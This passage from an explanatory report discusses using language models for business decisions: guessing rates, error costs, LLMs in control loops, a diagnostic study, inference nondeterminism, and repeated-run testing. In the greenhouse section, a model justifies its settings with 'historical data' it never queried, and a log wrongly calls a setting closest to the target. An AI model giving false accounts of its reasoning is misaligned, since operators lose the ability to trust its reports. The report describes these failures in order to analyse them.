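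Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because the text around them reads smoothly. A reviewer who checks every sentence of a draft will still miss what the draft leaves out. It helps to check the draft against a checklist drawn from the source files, like the one Toma and colleagues made from the original cards.

The check of the newly written cards was weaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the cards, was also one of the two main judges, and a section counted as wrong only if two judges agreed. The judges saw only the files that each card cited, so they could not detect contradictions with other files, and nobody checked their verdicts by hand. The figure of 26 correct cards out of 48 is therefore uncertain. In the earlier test of misplaced text, two people reviewed the cases the judges had flagged, confirming 28 and rejecting ten.

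A model may misread a source the same way twice, so a model from another company is a better second reader. Whoever signs the document should still open the sources before signing.

### How readily a model guesses

The worst invention in a document about a credit model would be a test that nobody ran. Some models are much more inclined than others to fill a gap with a guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent firm, asks factual questions from fields such as business, law and health, and calculates

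guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists for the test is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Rates can also differ greatly between models from one company. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

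The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, not among all questions. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another answers 60% correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. The first is wrong on 12% of all questions and the second on 2%. A low rate also doesn't mean that a model writes good documentation. LFM3-1.7B, for example, is a tiny model but has one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

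The test measures recall from memory, whereas a model that drafts documentation works from files, so the rates may not carry over. A lender can measure how often each candidate model guesses on the actual task by removing files from the loan model's records and having the candidate draft the documentation with the template and settings planned for the real work. If the fairness test is removed, for example, the lender can check whether the fairness section says "insufficient information" or describes a test anyway.

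## Infrequent decisions

How much harm a model's wrong guesses do depends partly on how many decisions rest on them. A rough estimate for one year is

expected harm = number of decisions × error rate × share of errors missed × cost of a missed error

Suppose a language model makes an error in 2% of decisions, and the checks on its decisions miss one error in ten. (The business figures here and below are invented.) If the model makes twelve decisions a year, it makes an error about once every four years, and the checks miss one about once every 42 years. If it makes a million decisions a year, it makes about 20,000 errors, and the checks miss about 2,000 of them. At $1,000 per missed error, the expected harm is $24 a year for the twelve decisions and $2 million a year for the million.

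A firm that makes twelve decisions a year can also spend more time and money on each than one that makes a million. An expert can spend a full day checking each of the twelve, but spending two minutes on each of the million would take about 33,000 hours, or the working year of 19 people. If each answer costs $5 in computing, the twelve cost $60 and the million cost $5 million. A model that takes ten minutes to answer is too slow for approving card payments but fast enough for choosing a supplier. For rare decisions, a firm can therefore use the strongest model, run it several times and review the answers thoroughly.

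### Why rare does not mean safe

Rare decisions are often much larger than frequent ones, which can cancel the advantage:

| | Card payments | Supplier contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 1,000,000 | 12 |
| Error rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of errors missed | 10% | 10% |
| Missed errors a year | 2,000 | 0.024 |
| Cost of a missed error | $50 | $5 million |
| Expected harm a year | $100,000 | $120,000 |

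The totals are similar, but the card company loses about $100,000 every year and can budget for it. The manufacturer loses nothing in almost 98 years out of 100, but in the others it loses at least $5 million, which could bankrupt it. The card company can also release a wrongly blocked payment within minutes, while the manufacturer may be tied to a bad contract for years.

A firm that uses a model for only a few decisions a year learns little about the model's error rate. With 12 decisions a year, a model with a 2% error rate has a 78% chance of making no errors in its first year. A model with a 10% error rate has a 28% chance, so a year without errors is weak evidence that a model is reliable. The outcomes may also take years to appear, as with loans.

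Some rare decisions set a rule for many frequent ones. If a model recommends a lender's approval cutoff once a month, it makes only twelve recommendations a year, but an estimate of the harm from a bad one has to include every applicant it affects.

### Two-speed control

Engineers use the same structure on purpose in two-speed control. A language model occasionally sets goals or parameters, and an optimizer or a trained controller acts continuously within them.

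*LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this design in simulations of two systems. One was an expressway with eight controlled on-ramps. The language model chose a mode for each ramp every three minutes, and a simple feedback controller operated the ramps every minute. The other was a virtual power plant, a group of solar panels, batteries, electric cars and heating systems that an operator runs as one. The model chose modes every 30 minutes, and an optimizer calculated the actions every five minutes within its built-in limits.

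He and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, for each system by trial and error. The model proposed several decisions from the same starting point, and a simulator played out the consequences of each over four intervals. With only one interval, training would have favored decisions that help immediately but do damage later. Using four intervals instead of one raised traffic throughput by 1.88% and lowered energy costs by 2.69%.

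The next table compares several ways to choose the modes. The baseline is each system's standard control method, and the tests used more realistic simulators than training did.

| Who chooses the modes | Traffic throughput | Energy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | +6.62% | −4.37% |
| Trained controller without a language model | +3.46% | −1.92% |
| Nobody (one fixed setting) | +1.45% | +0.31% |
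| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt only | +0.43% | +2.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompt only | +0.13% | +3.36% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | −2.06% | +7.91% |

Without training for the task, all three language models did worse than a fixed setting. Newer models may do better, but an operator should compare a model with a fixed setting before using the model. About half of the improvement on the expressway could also have been achieved without a language model.

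The results also depended on the simulator. A controller trained to operate the ramps directly had the highest throughput in the training simulator, but its throughput fell 10% in the realistic one and was no longer the highest. The fine-tuned language model's throughput fell 4%. A real expressway will differ from both simulators, and nobody has tried the system on one.

The expressway model makes a decision every three minutes, or more than 175,000 a year, which is hardly "occasionally". Its safety depends mainly on the layer below, which limits the effects of a bad decision. That protection is incomplete, because an optimizer will efficiently pursue a badly chosen goal. For example, it could empty the battery just before the evening price peak without breaking any physical limit.

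### Keeping the model out of live operation

A language model can also have a design-time role, in which it helps to train the fast controller but not to run it. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this for simulated power grids from three public contests. Their controller learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards. When an action went badly, a language model suggested an alternative, which the simulator tested. Later in training, the language model also adjusted the rewards for actions whose effects took time to appear.

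The first contest's grid has 36 substations and more than 60,000 possible actions. The survival rate measures how well a controller kept the grid running:

| Controller | Survival rate | Time for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with GPT-4o's help, then alone | 92.7% | 39 seconds |
| Contest-winning method, no language model | 78.3% | 46 seconds |
| GPT-4o deciding alone | 41.7% | 3,415 seconds |

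The trained controller needed only 364 of GPT-4o's corrections. On the hardest grid, with 118 substations, the best version had a survival rate of only 54.3%, compared with 22.2% for GPT-4o alone.

This grid needs a decision only every five minutes, and 3,415 seconds is about 1% of a single three-day test scenario. Wan and colleagues argue that language models are too slow for control loops that need an answer within a second, but here GPT-4o's poor decisions were a better reason than its speed to keep it out of live operation. They attribute those decisions to the difficulty of keeping track of delayed effects over hundreds of steps. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

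### Putting the model in the loop

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of language models in control engineering and describes them as extending what engineers can do, not replacing engineers. But some researchers have let a model choose every action.

*Pretrained LLMs as Real-Time Controllers for Robot Operated Serial Production Line* (Waseem, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on deciding which machines the robots on a simulated production line should load. With two machines and one robot, GPT-4 and a controller trained by reinforcement learning each produced about 45 parts in an eight-hour shift, compared with about 25 under fixed rules such as "first come, first served". On a line with four machines, two robots and random breakdowns, the trained controller made 89 parts on average. GPT-4 made fewer, though still more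 than the fixed rules, and left the second robot idle much of the time.

The comparison with fixed rules is less favorable to GPT-4 than it looks. The prompt listed the conditions under which a robot could load each machine and included an instruction to prefer machine 4, then 3, then 2, then 1. A few lines of code could apply the same instructions faster and without mistakes, but the study did not test such code. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could follow a good rule, and the people who wrote the rule may deserve the credit for the extra parts.

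*Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) tested GPT-4o as the controller of a real greenhouse, about half a meter wide, with a plant, a heater and a fan. GPT-4o received the current and target temperatures and set the heater and fan. Some versions of the controller could also look up past experiments or use a prediction model to estimate the effect of a setting. All versions followed the target reasonably well, but none was best at both holding the temperature and saving energy. Operators could change the priorities by rewriting a sentence in the prompt, which is easier than redesigning a conventional controller.

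In one published log, a language model controlling a greenhouse had to warm it from 28.4°C to 31°C. It set the heater to 75% but also switched on the fan, which blows in cooler air. It justified these settings with "historical data", though it never ran the query that would have retrieved the past temperatures. Rasheed and colleagues recommend a gate that blocks any action unless the model has retrieved at least one row of data.

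Another error appears in an example that the paper presents as a success. The target was 30°C, and the prediction tool gave 30.08°C for full heating and 28.93°C for 80% heating. GPT-4o chose 80%, which the log wrongly lists as the setting closest to the target. The logs are summaries, so the false statement may have come from the summary rather than from GPT-4o. GPT-4o also explained that full heating could overshoot, which sounds sensible and makes the mistake easy to miss. One line of code that picks the setting with the smallest difference from the target would have avoided it.

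In a small greenhouse, the next decision can correct a bad one a minute later. Where mistakes can be corrected that quickly, experimenting with a language model in the control loop can be acceptable. But for routine control, these studies give little reason to prefer a language model to a conventional controller, except that users can conveniently change its goals in plain language.

### One-off choices

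A firm entering a new market or choosing a main supplier makes the decision once, so it cannot train a controller for it. A language model can help by structuring the options, criticizing a plan or recommending a choice.

Suppose a manufacturer needs 100,000 metal castings a year. Supplier A charges $9 each and supplier B charges $10, so A would save $100,000 a year. If the chosen supplier failed to deliver, the factory would stop and lose $2 million.

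The model might help structure the decision by adding options the buyers had not considered, such as splitting the order or buying from A and keeping a reserve. As a critic, it might flag that both suppliers may get their metal from the same foundry, which would make splitting the order less protective than it seems. The buyers can check this with a phone call, and a useless suggestion wastes only a few minutes. The main danger is that they stop looking for options themselves.

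A recommendation is much harder to check. If supplier A saves $100,000 a year and a supplier failure would cost $2 million, A is cheaper overall only if its yearly risk of failing is less than five percentage points above B's. A language model can write a persuasive case for A without estimating that risk. The buyers should therefore ask which facts would reverse the recommendation, have ordinary code calculate the threshold, and spend their time investigating A's finances and delivery record.

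Such recommendations are hard to evaluate, since the firm sees only the result of the option it chose. Medicine offers better evidence because many cases have a known answer. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on a study in which models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but weaker at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. If the same is true in business, models may be worse at listing options than at choosing among them, although listing looks like the safer role. A firm that uses a model to structure a decision should therefore not treat the model's list of options as complete.

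A firm can also test a model on the firm's past decisions, giving the model only the information available at the time and leaving out well-known cases it may have memorized.

It is better to treat reordering stock as one repeated problem and use a tested program, like those that Baek's models wrote, even though the orders may look like one-off decisions.

### The argument against language as a basis

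Some critics think language models should not make quantitative decisions at all, however capable they become. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, make this case for decisions such as pricing insurance, allocating capital and triaging patients. All three are affiliated with Duo Dimensio, a company that develops the kind of system they recommend instead. They say that a model for such decisions needs four properties:

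- **Fidelity:** its input preserves the information needed to answer the question.
- **Reproducibility:** the same input, settings and version always give the same output.
- **Lineage:** a program can trace every output to the records behind it.
- **Calibration:** its stated uncertainty matches how often it is wrong, and it declines to answer when it has too little evidence.

Their mathematical argument concerns fidelity. Suppose a question has *m* possible answers, and a verbal description of the data leaves *η* bits of uncertainty about which is right. Then any model that sees only the description has

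probability of error ≥ (*η* − 1) / log₂(*m* − 1)

For example, suppose an insurer asks which of 1,000 possible values its losses will reach, and the description "losses are rising" leaves 32 of them equally likely. That is five bits of uncertainty, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 40%, though even the best guess would be wrong 97% of the time. A larger model can't do better, because the description doesn't contain the information needed to choose among the 32 values.

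The result is sound but applies only when the description replaces the data. If the insurer puts the complete records in the prompt, *η* can be zero, and the formula no longer rules out a correct answer. Vandeventer and colleagues accept this for small tasks but argue that large records don't fit in a prompt, since a mid-sized company's computer network can log more than a million connections a day. They add that a model trained on prose is poorly suited to working with numbers, and that its answer would still lack the other three properties.

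A model can avoid much of the size problem by querying a database and running code. Vandeventer and colleagues agree, but say that the tool then does the reasoning while the language model serves as an interface. This resembles the design of Bray and colleagues, in which the model interprets a question and tested code answers it. The remaining dispute is about code that the model writes itself, which Vandeventer and colleagues argue can be no more reproducible than the process that generated it. But by their own definition, a model trained by a random process is reproducible once someone freezes it, so a frozen, tested program should also count as reproducible.

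Their main practical evidence is a network-security system that Wild co-wrote a paper about. A trained controller chooses the next step in an investigation in under 100 milliseconds, and a language model then writes an explanation. Writing the explanation takes 60% of the total delay, which has a median of 6.3 seconds. On recorded network traffic, 91% of the system's alarms were correct, and it found 87% of the staged attacks. These results support keeping a language model out of fast decisions. But the paper compares the system with other specialized detectors, so it does not show how well a language model would have decided.

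The control experiments support both sides. The models that He and colleagues only prompted did badly, as the argument implies. But their fine-tuned language model did better than a trained controller that received equivalent information in numerical form. Vandeventer and colleagues dismiss fine-tuning as a patch, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The fine-tuned model did, however, rely on an ordinary controller or optimizer to carry out its decisions.

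### The diagnostic study

The best-known recent evidence of strong judgment comes from medicine. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* presented a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. *Science* published the study the same day. The system receives each case in stages. It asks questions, orders tests and decides when it has enough information to name a diagnosis. Several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, challenge each other and weigh the expected value of each test against its cost.

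박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without. On emergency-department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

This is a large advantage on a task that requires gathering evidence as well as interpreting it. It counts against the view that language models can only polish the wording of decisions made elsewhere. It doesn't refute the fidelity argument, because in a published case someone has already examined the patient, noticed what mattered and written down enough to reach the diagnosis.

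The comparison with physicians also has limits. 박 cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues more generally that text-only simulations put physicians at a disadvantage, and calls such studies scientifically invalid. That seems too strong, because the studies measure a real ability and the format may not explain a gap of 47 percentage points. But they can't show how the same physicians would do with a patient in front of them.

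Even a fair comparison would supply only one of the four numbers in the harm formula. At 83% accuracy, about 52 of 304 diagnoses would be wrong. A hospital would also need to know how many of these errors its doctors would notice, and how badly the rest would harm patients. Mistaking one untreatable disease for another may change little, while missing an infection can kill a patient within days. A doctor who is right less often but rules out the deadliest conditions first may do less harm. The number of cases also matters, and a hospital sees far more ordinary cases than difficult ones of the kind published in medical journals.

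Diagnosis is also only one step in treating a patient. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* points out that physicians make a series of connected decisions about symptoms, tests, treatment and follow-up. If a model gets each of five steps right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets the whole case right 59% of the time. An earlier study in *Science* led to claims that a language model had outperformed doctors in emergency-room decisions. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model's task had been to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients.

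The new study was a simulation and did not establish whether patients would do better (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). The reported savings on tests are estimates (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, 2026). Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients. That study would be most useful for deployment if it compared doctors who use the system with doctors who don't, and counted deaths, complications and unnecessary treatments as well as correct diagnoses. A hospital that wants to start sooner can use the system for second opinions in difficult cases, which are infrequent enough for a specialist to examine each suggestion. In this role, the system can suggest a disease that nobody had considered, but it can't order the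 treatment.

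## Determinism: why the same input can give different outputs

A doctor who asks a language model twice for a second opinion on the same case may get two different answers. A system is deterministic if the same input under the same configuration always gives the same output. The scorecard in the loan example is deterministic, but most language-model services aren't, even at a temperature of zero. Customers can easily remove some causes of this variation, but others are outside their control.

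### Where the differences come from

Sampling at a temperature above zero deliberately introduces variation. In the earlier example, where "approve" has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, two runs on the same application give different answers 39% of the time. The software gets its random numbers from a generator, and starting the generator from the same number, called a seed, reproduces the same picks. A seeded decision is repeatable but still arbitrary, since the same applicant might be approved with seed 42 and refused with seed 43. At a temperature of zero, there is no random pick.

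Rounding can still change the result, because computers keep a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips work in binary and often keep more digits, but the order of addition can change their results too. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in random orders.

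A language model computes a huge number of such sums for every token. The final scores usually differ only slightly, but if two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one scores highest. The model then continues from different text, and the outputs may drift further apart. This is more likely in longer outputs. If rounding changes one token in 10,000 (an invented rate), an answer of ten tokens changes about 0.1% of the time, and a chain of reasoning of 10,000 tokens about 63% of the time.

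Rounding alone doesn't make outputs vary, because a chip that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same total. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a graphics chip can repeat one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times with identical results. The order changes mainly because of the load on the server, which processes requests from many customers together in a batch. If the batch is large, each core of the chip can compute a whole sum. If it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and then add their partial results. Rounding to three significant digits, a busy server might add 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right and get 1,000, while a quiet one might add the two 4s on a separate core and get 1,010. The customer sent the same request both times and can't see the other requests in the batch.

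Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at a temperature of zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Both continuations are true, but server load can also change whether an answer is right. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed only the load and got a different answer to 33 of 1,319 school math problems, or 2.5%.

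Outputs can also vary for reasons outside the model. Many systems search a collection of documents and put the most relevant passages into the prompt. If two passages have the same relevance score, the search may return them in either order, which changes the prompt. In *LLM Output Drift*, a study from IBM, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) prevent this by ordering tied passages by document section and then passage number. They attribute some of the variation in their earlier runs to retrieval order. But an appendix reports that changing the order had no effect on consistency at a temperature of zero, so it is unclear how much this fix helped.

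An agent's tools can also return something new. If an agent looks up a customer's balance on Monday and again on Friday, a different answer may be what the user wants. A follow-up study, *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the team supplies frozen responses. A replay needs more than a list of the old responses, because the agent may make a tool call it didn't make the first time. The team has to decide beforehand what the agent receives in that case, and it must undo any changes the agent made to the test data before the next attempt.

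The model or software behind a name can also change. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a fault that Anthropic reported in September 2025, in which an error in the compiled sampling software caused random anomalies in Claude's answers at certain batch sizes. Other changes are deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), text from three existing models, including Claude Opus 4.7, carries a watermark as of November 3, 2026. Text watermarks usually influence the choice of tokens, so the same request could get different wording after such a change, even under the same model name.

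### Batch-invariant computation

Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect of server load with batch-invariant computation, in which the chip adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Three kinds of operation in a language model need it: matrix multiplication, normalization (which rescales numbers), and attention (which relates each token to the earlier ones).

For matrix multiplication, the software can divide the work in one fixed way for all batch sizes. Attention is harder because its sums get longer as the text grows. The usual software calculates how many parts it needs to keep the chip busy and then divides the text evenly, so 1,000 tokens might become four parts of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts, so it always divides 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232, and it adds the results in the same order.

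With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. It also made generation slower, because a fixed division of the work leaves parts of the chip idle at some batch sizes. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Companies that run open models on their own servers can now turn on deterministic inference in SGLang and vLLM, the two widely used serving programs. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta for certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips and lists the models its developers have tested. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar setting that also gives random sampling a default seed of 42, so outputs repeat even at temperatures above zero.

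When the SGLang version first came out, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it was slow. Later tests on larger models found much bigger slowdowns:

| Test | Model | Time compared with standard software |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, improved version | Qwen3-8B | 1.6 times |
| LMSYS, first SGLang version | Qwen3-8B | 1.3 times on average |
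| Xin and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B | 1.6–6.3 times |
| Xin and colleagues, vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B | 2.8–10.3 times |
| Xin and colleagues, their own method | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B | 1.04–1.17 times |

The first two rows measure the time for a whole set of requests on one chip, while the others measure the time per token on four chips under several kinds of load. The figures therefore don't mean that the switches got slower over time.

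Xin and colleagues got their low figures by keeping most of the fast software. A serving program contains many routines for the same calculation and chooses among them partly by batch size. Many of these routines are batch-invariant on their own, so fixing the few values that determine the choice is enough. The team has to tune those values for its expected traffic, and tuning them for the wrong kind of traffic can make the server about four times slower. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches so that they always have the same shape. With most fast routines, moving a token to another place in a batch of the same shape doesn't change its result.

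A firm that makes few decisions may not need any of this. If it runs the model on its own server, sends one request at a time and clears the stored results of earlier requests, the server should do the sums in the same order each time. This leaves most of the server's capacity unused, which matters little if the firm decides on only twelve supplier contracts a year.

The switches also don't guarantee determinism for every model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the full list of token scores, bit by bit, when the same text reached the model in different ways. They varied the batch, processed long prompts in pieces of different sizes, reused stored results from earlier requests, and compared text the model had just generated with the same text supplied as a prompt. In vLLM's batch-invariant mode, Llama-3.1-8B passed all 784 comparisons. Gemma3-4B passed 447 at best and failed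 some in which only the batch had changed. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models. A difference in the scores doesn't always change the chosen token, so the outputs may have matched more often than the scores did. Still, a team should test its own model and settings before promising identical outputs.

Qin and colleagues built a serving program and proved mathematically that it is deterministic, assuming that certain components, such as the compiler, are correct. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It was faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

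### What customers of a hosted service can fix

Most companies use the strongest models through a provider's servers, where they can't choose the batch or the routines. Providers have a financial reason not to offer determinism for single requests. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding one request that had to be deterministic to ten ordinary ones forced the whole batch to use the slower routines, which cut throughput by 56%.

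Customers can still fix the prompt, the tool definitions, the model version and often the answer format. A format that allows only "approve", "deny" or "refer to underwriter" removes differences in wording, but the decision can still change.

Some current models no longer let customers set the temperature to zero, though many customers assume they can. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any request with a non-default temperature, and the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 can do so too. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 also always "think", writing out reasoning before they answer. Customers can influence how much these models think but can't turn it off. Longer outputs have more places to diverge, so a one-word decision from such a model may depend on thousands of earlier tokens that vary from run to run.

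Even when a provider accepts a temperature of zero, outputs can vary. Khatchadourian gave agents 50 invented transaction alerts to escalate, dismiss or investigate further. With the temperature set to zero, Google's Gemini Flash reached the same decision in all three runs on only 68% of the alerts. For Anthropic's models, the experiment's log recorded a temperature of zero, but the program had never sent that setting, so the models ran at their default. A company should log what its software actually sends to the provider as well as what someone meant it to send.

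Providers also retire models. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, 2025, and scheduled its retirement for November 30, 2026, 14 months later. A US consumer lender must keep its records for 25 months, so it may have to explain a decision after the provider has retired the model that contributed to it.

### Are small models more deterministic?

Khatchadourian and Franco's IBM study, from November 2025, suggests that banks can get determinism by choosing small models. The researchers ran five models on three tasks at temperatures of 0 and 0.2, with 16 runs for each combination, or 480 runs in total. The models answered questions about the annual reports of three large banks, wrote database queries in a language called SQL, and summarized notes for clients in a fixed format. Consistency is the share of runs with exactly the same text. At a temperature of zero, it was:

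| Model | Where it ran | Questions on reports | Database queries | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Local computer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | IBM's cloud | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | IBM's cloud | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | IBM's cloud | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | IBM's cloud | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The numbers in four of the models' names give their size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that large models are inherently less deterministic. They recommend models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for all regulated tasks, including credit decisions, and classify GPT-OSS-120B as non-compliant whatever its settings.

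With only 16 runs per condition, the percentages are rough. The 95% confidence interval is 3.5% to 36.0% for a result of 12.5% (two runs out of 16), and 80.6% to 100% for a result of 100%. Even the "fully consistent" models might therefore produce a different text in almost one run in five. In the follow-up study, Qwen2.5-7B repeated its decision in all eight runs on every transaction alert, but on only 94% of cases in a second task about faulty data.

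The two intervals don't overlap, so GPT-OSS-120B really was less consistent than the two small models in this experiment. But more runs of the same five models can't show that size was the reason, because the models differ in many other ways. GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, so it writes more tokens before its answer. It is also a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only a small part of its network for each token, about 5 billion parameters, which is fewer than either small model uses.

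The models ran under different conditions. Qwen2.5-7B ran on a local computer, where the researchers controlled the load, and the others ran on a cloud service. Running in the cloud can't fully explain the inconsistency, because Granite-3-8B was fully consistent there. But a cloud provider may use different chips, software and batch sizes for each model, and the study did not measure those. Raising the temperature to 0.2 adds randomness, which should have lowered GPT-OSS-120B's consistency, but it stayed at 12.5% on two tasks and rose to 31.3% on database queries. This suggests that sampling was not the only cause of the varying outputs, although the rise could be due to chance, with so few runs.

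Other experiments give more direct evidence against model size as the cause. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a model with 235 billion parameters, without changing the model. vLLM's developers report that they have verified batch invariance on GPT-OSS-120B and the far larger DeepSeek-V3. Small models' outputs also vary when the load changes. In LMSYS's tests with standard software, Qwen3-8B gave three or four different outputs in 50 trials of a single prompt, and up to 18 in a harder test. With deterministic software, it gave the same output in every trial of each test.

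The IBM study therefore supports testing a model on the service where it will run, but it is weak evidence for preferring a small model. A bank that chose a small model, as the study recommends, could lose accuracy to gain consistency that a larger model on better-configured servers might also provide. Khatchadourian and Franco say they measured repeatability, not correctness.

### What determinism is good for

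Auditors can learn more from rerunning a past decision if the system is deterministic. Suppose an auditor reruns a refused loan application under the stored configuration, and the output differs from the record. If the system is deterministic, something in the configuration or the record must be wrong, whereas a nondeterministic system may give a different output even when both are correct.

Determinism also helps engineers find faults. If they remove a sentence from the prompt and the model stops misreading a payslip, they know the removal changed the result on that payslip. Without determinism, they would need many runs before and after the change to tell an improvement from luck.

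Determinism also means that identical cases get identical treatment. Without it, two applicants with the same file could get different decisions because one applied at a busy time of day. That would be hard to justify to the applicant who was refused, even if both decisions were defensible.

This protection applies only to inputs that are identical to the last character. An income of "$4,500 a month" is the same as "$54,000 a year", but the tokens differ, so a deterministic model may approve one version and deny the other every time. Detecting this requires tests with reworded inputs. Determinism also doesn't ensure fairness between similar applicants. The models that treated the same mortgage application differently depending on the neighborhood could have been fully deterministic.

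A deterministic system can also be wrong every time. Qin and colleagues note that their definition of determinism allows outputs that differ from what the model should have computed, as long as they always differ in the same way. Repeating a wrong answer can make it look more trustworthy. If a model gives "approve" a probability of 51% and "deny" 49%, it will approve in every run at a temperature of zero, and someone who sees only the answers won't know how close the decision was. They could find out by running the case several times at a higher temperature, or by looking at the probabilities if the provider shows them.

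### When to store the output instead

A company can often save a model's output instead of generating it again. If a model reads a monthly income of $4,500 from a payslip, the lender should store that figure and use it in the scorecard, the refusal notice and any later review. If the lender ran the model again for each of these, it might get different incomes, and the notice could give a reason that did not apply to the decision.

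A stored output is also better evidence than a rerun. If a regulator asks why the lender refused an application last year, the stored output shows what the model wrote at the time, while a rerun shows only what it writes now. Storage works with any model, including one the provider has since retired, and costs almost nothing compared with deterministic serving. But the lender has to keep every attempt, as Khatchadourian recommends. If a program asks the model again after an error and saves only the last answer, the record won't show that the first answer was different.

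A system can treat identical inputs equally by storing its outputs. When it receives exactly the same input again, it returns the saved answer. The lookup has to include the versions of the prompt, model and data, or the system will keep using old answers after one of these changes. The system will also repeat a wrong answer until someone deletes it.

A stored output can't show what the model would have done with a different input. Suppose a language model, instead of a scorecard, had refused the applicant with the missing credit limit, and the applicant asks whether the correct limit would have changed the decision. The lender has to run the model again with the corrected file. If the model is deterministic and still available, one run answers the question. If its outputs vary, the lender needs many runs with both the original and corrected files, and can only estimate how often each would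 have led to an approval. An outside auditor checking whether a stored answer came from the stated model has the same problem, since a rerun proves little if the same model can give different answers to the same input.

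## Repeated runs: measuring agreement and compliance with rules

When a model's outputs vary, one run of a case shows only one of the results the model could have given. To learn how the system usually behaves, a lender has to run the same case many times and compare the runs. It can compare their decisions, sequences of tool calls, correctness and compliance with rules. A system can do well on any of these and badly on the others.

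### Four measurements on the same runs

Suppose a lender's agent checks an applicant's identity, orders a credit report, computes the score, and then approves, refuses or refers the application. The lender forbids ordering the report before checking identity. This applicant should go to an underwriter. Three runs of the case (all invented) might look like this:

| Run | Order of calls | Decision | Right decision? | Rule kept? |
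|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity, report, score | Refer | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Report, identity, score | Refer | Yes | No |
| 3 | Identity, report, score | Refuse | No | Yes |

Two of the three runs give the same decision, two take the same path, two are right, and two follow the rule. All four measurements are therefore 67%, but only run 1 does what the lender wanted.

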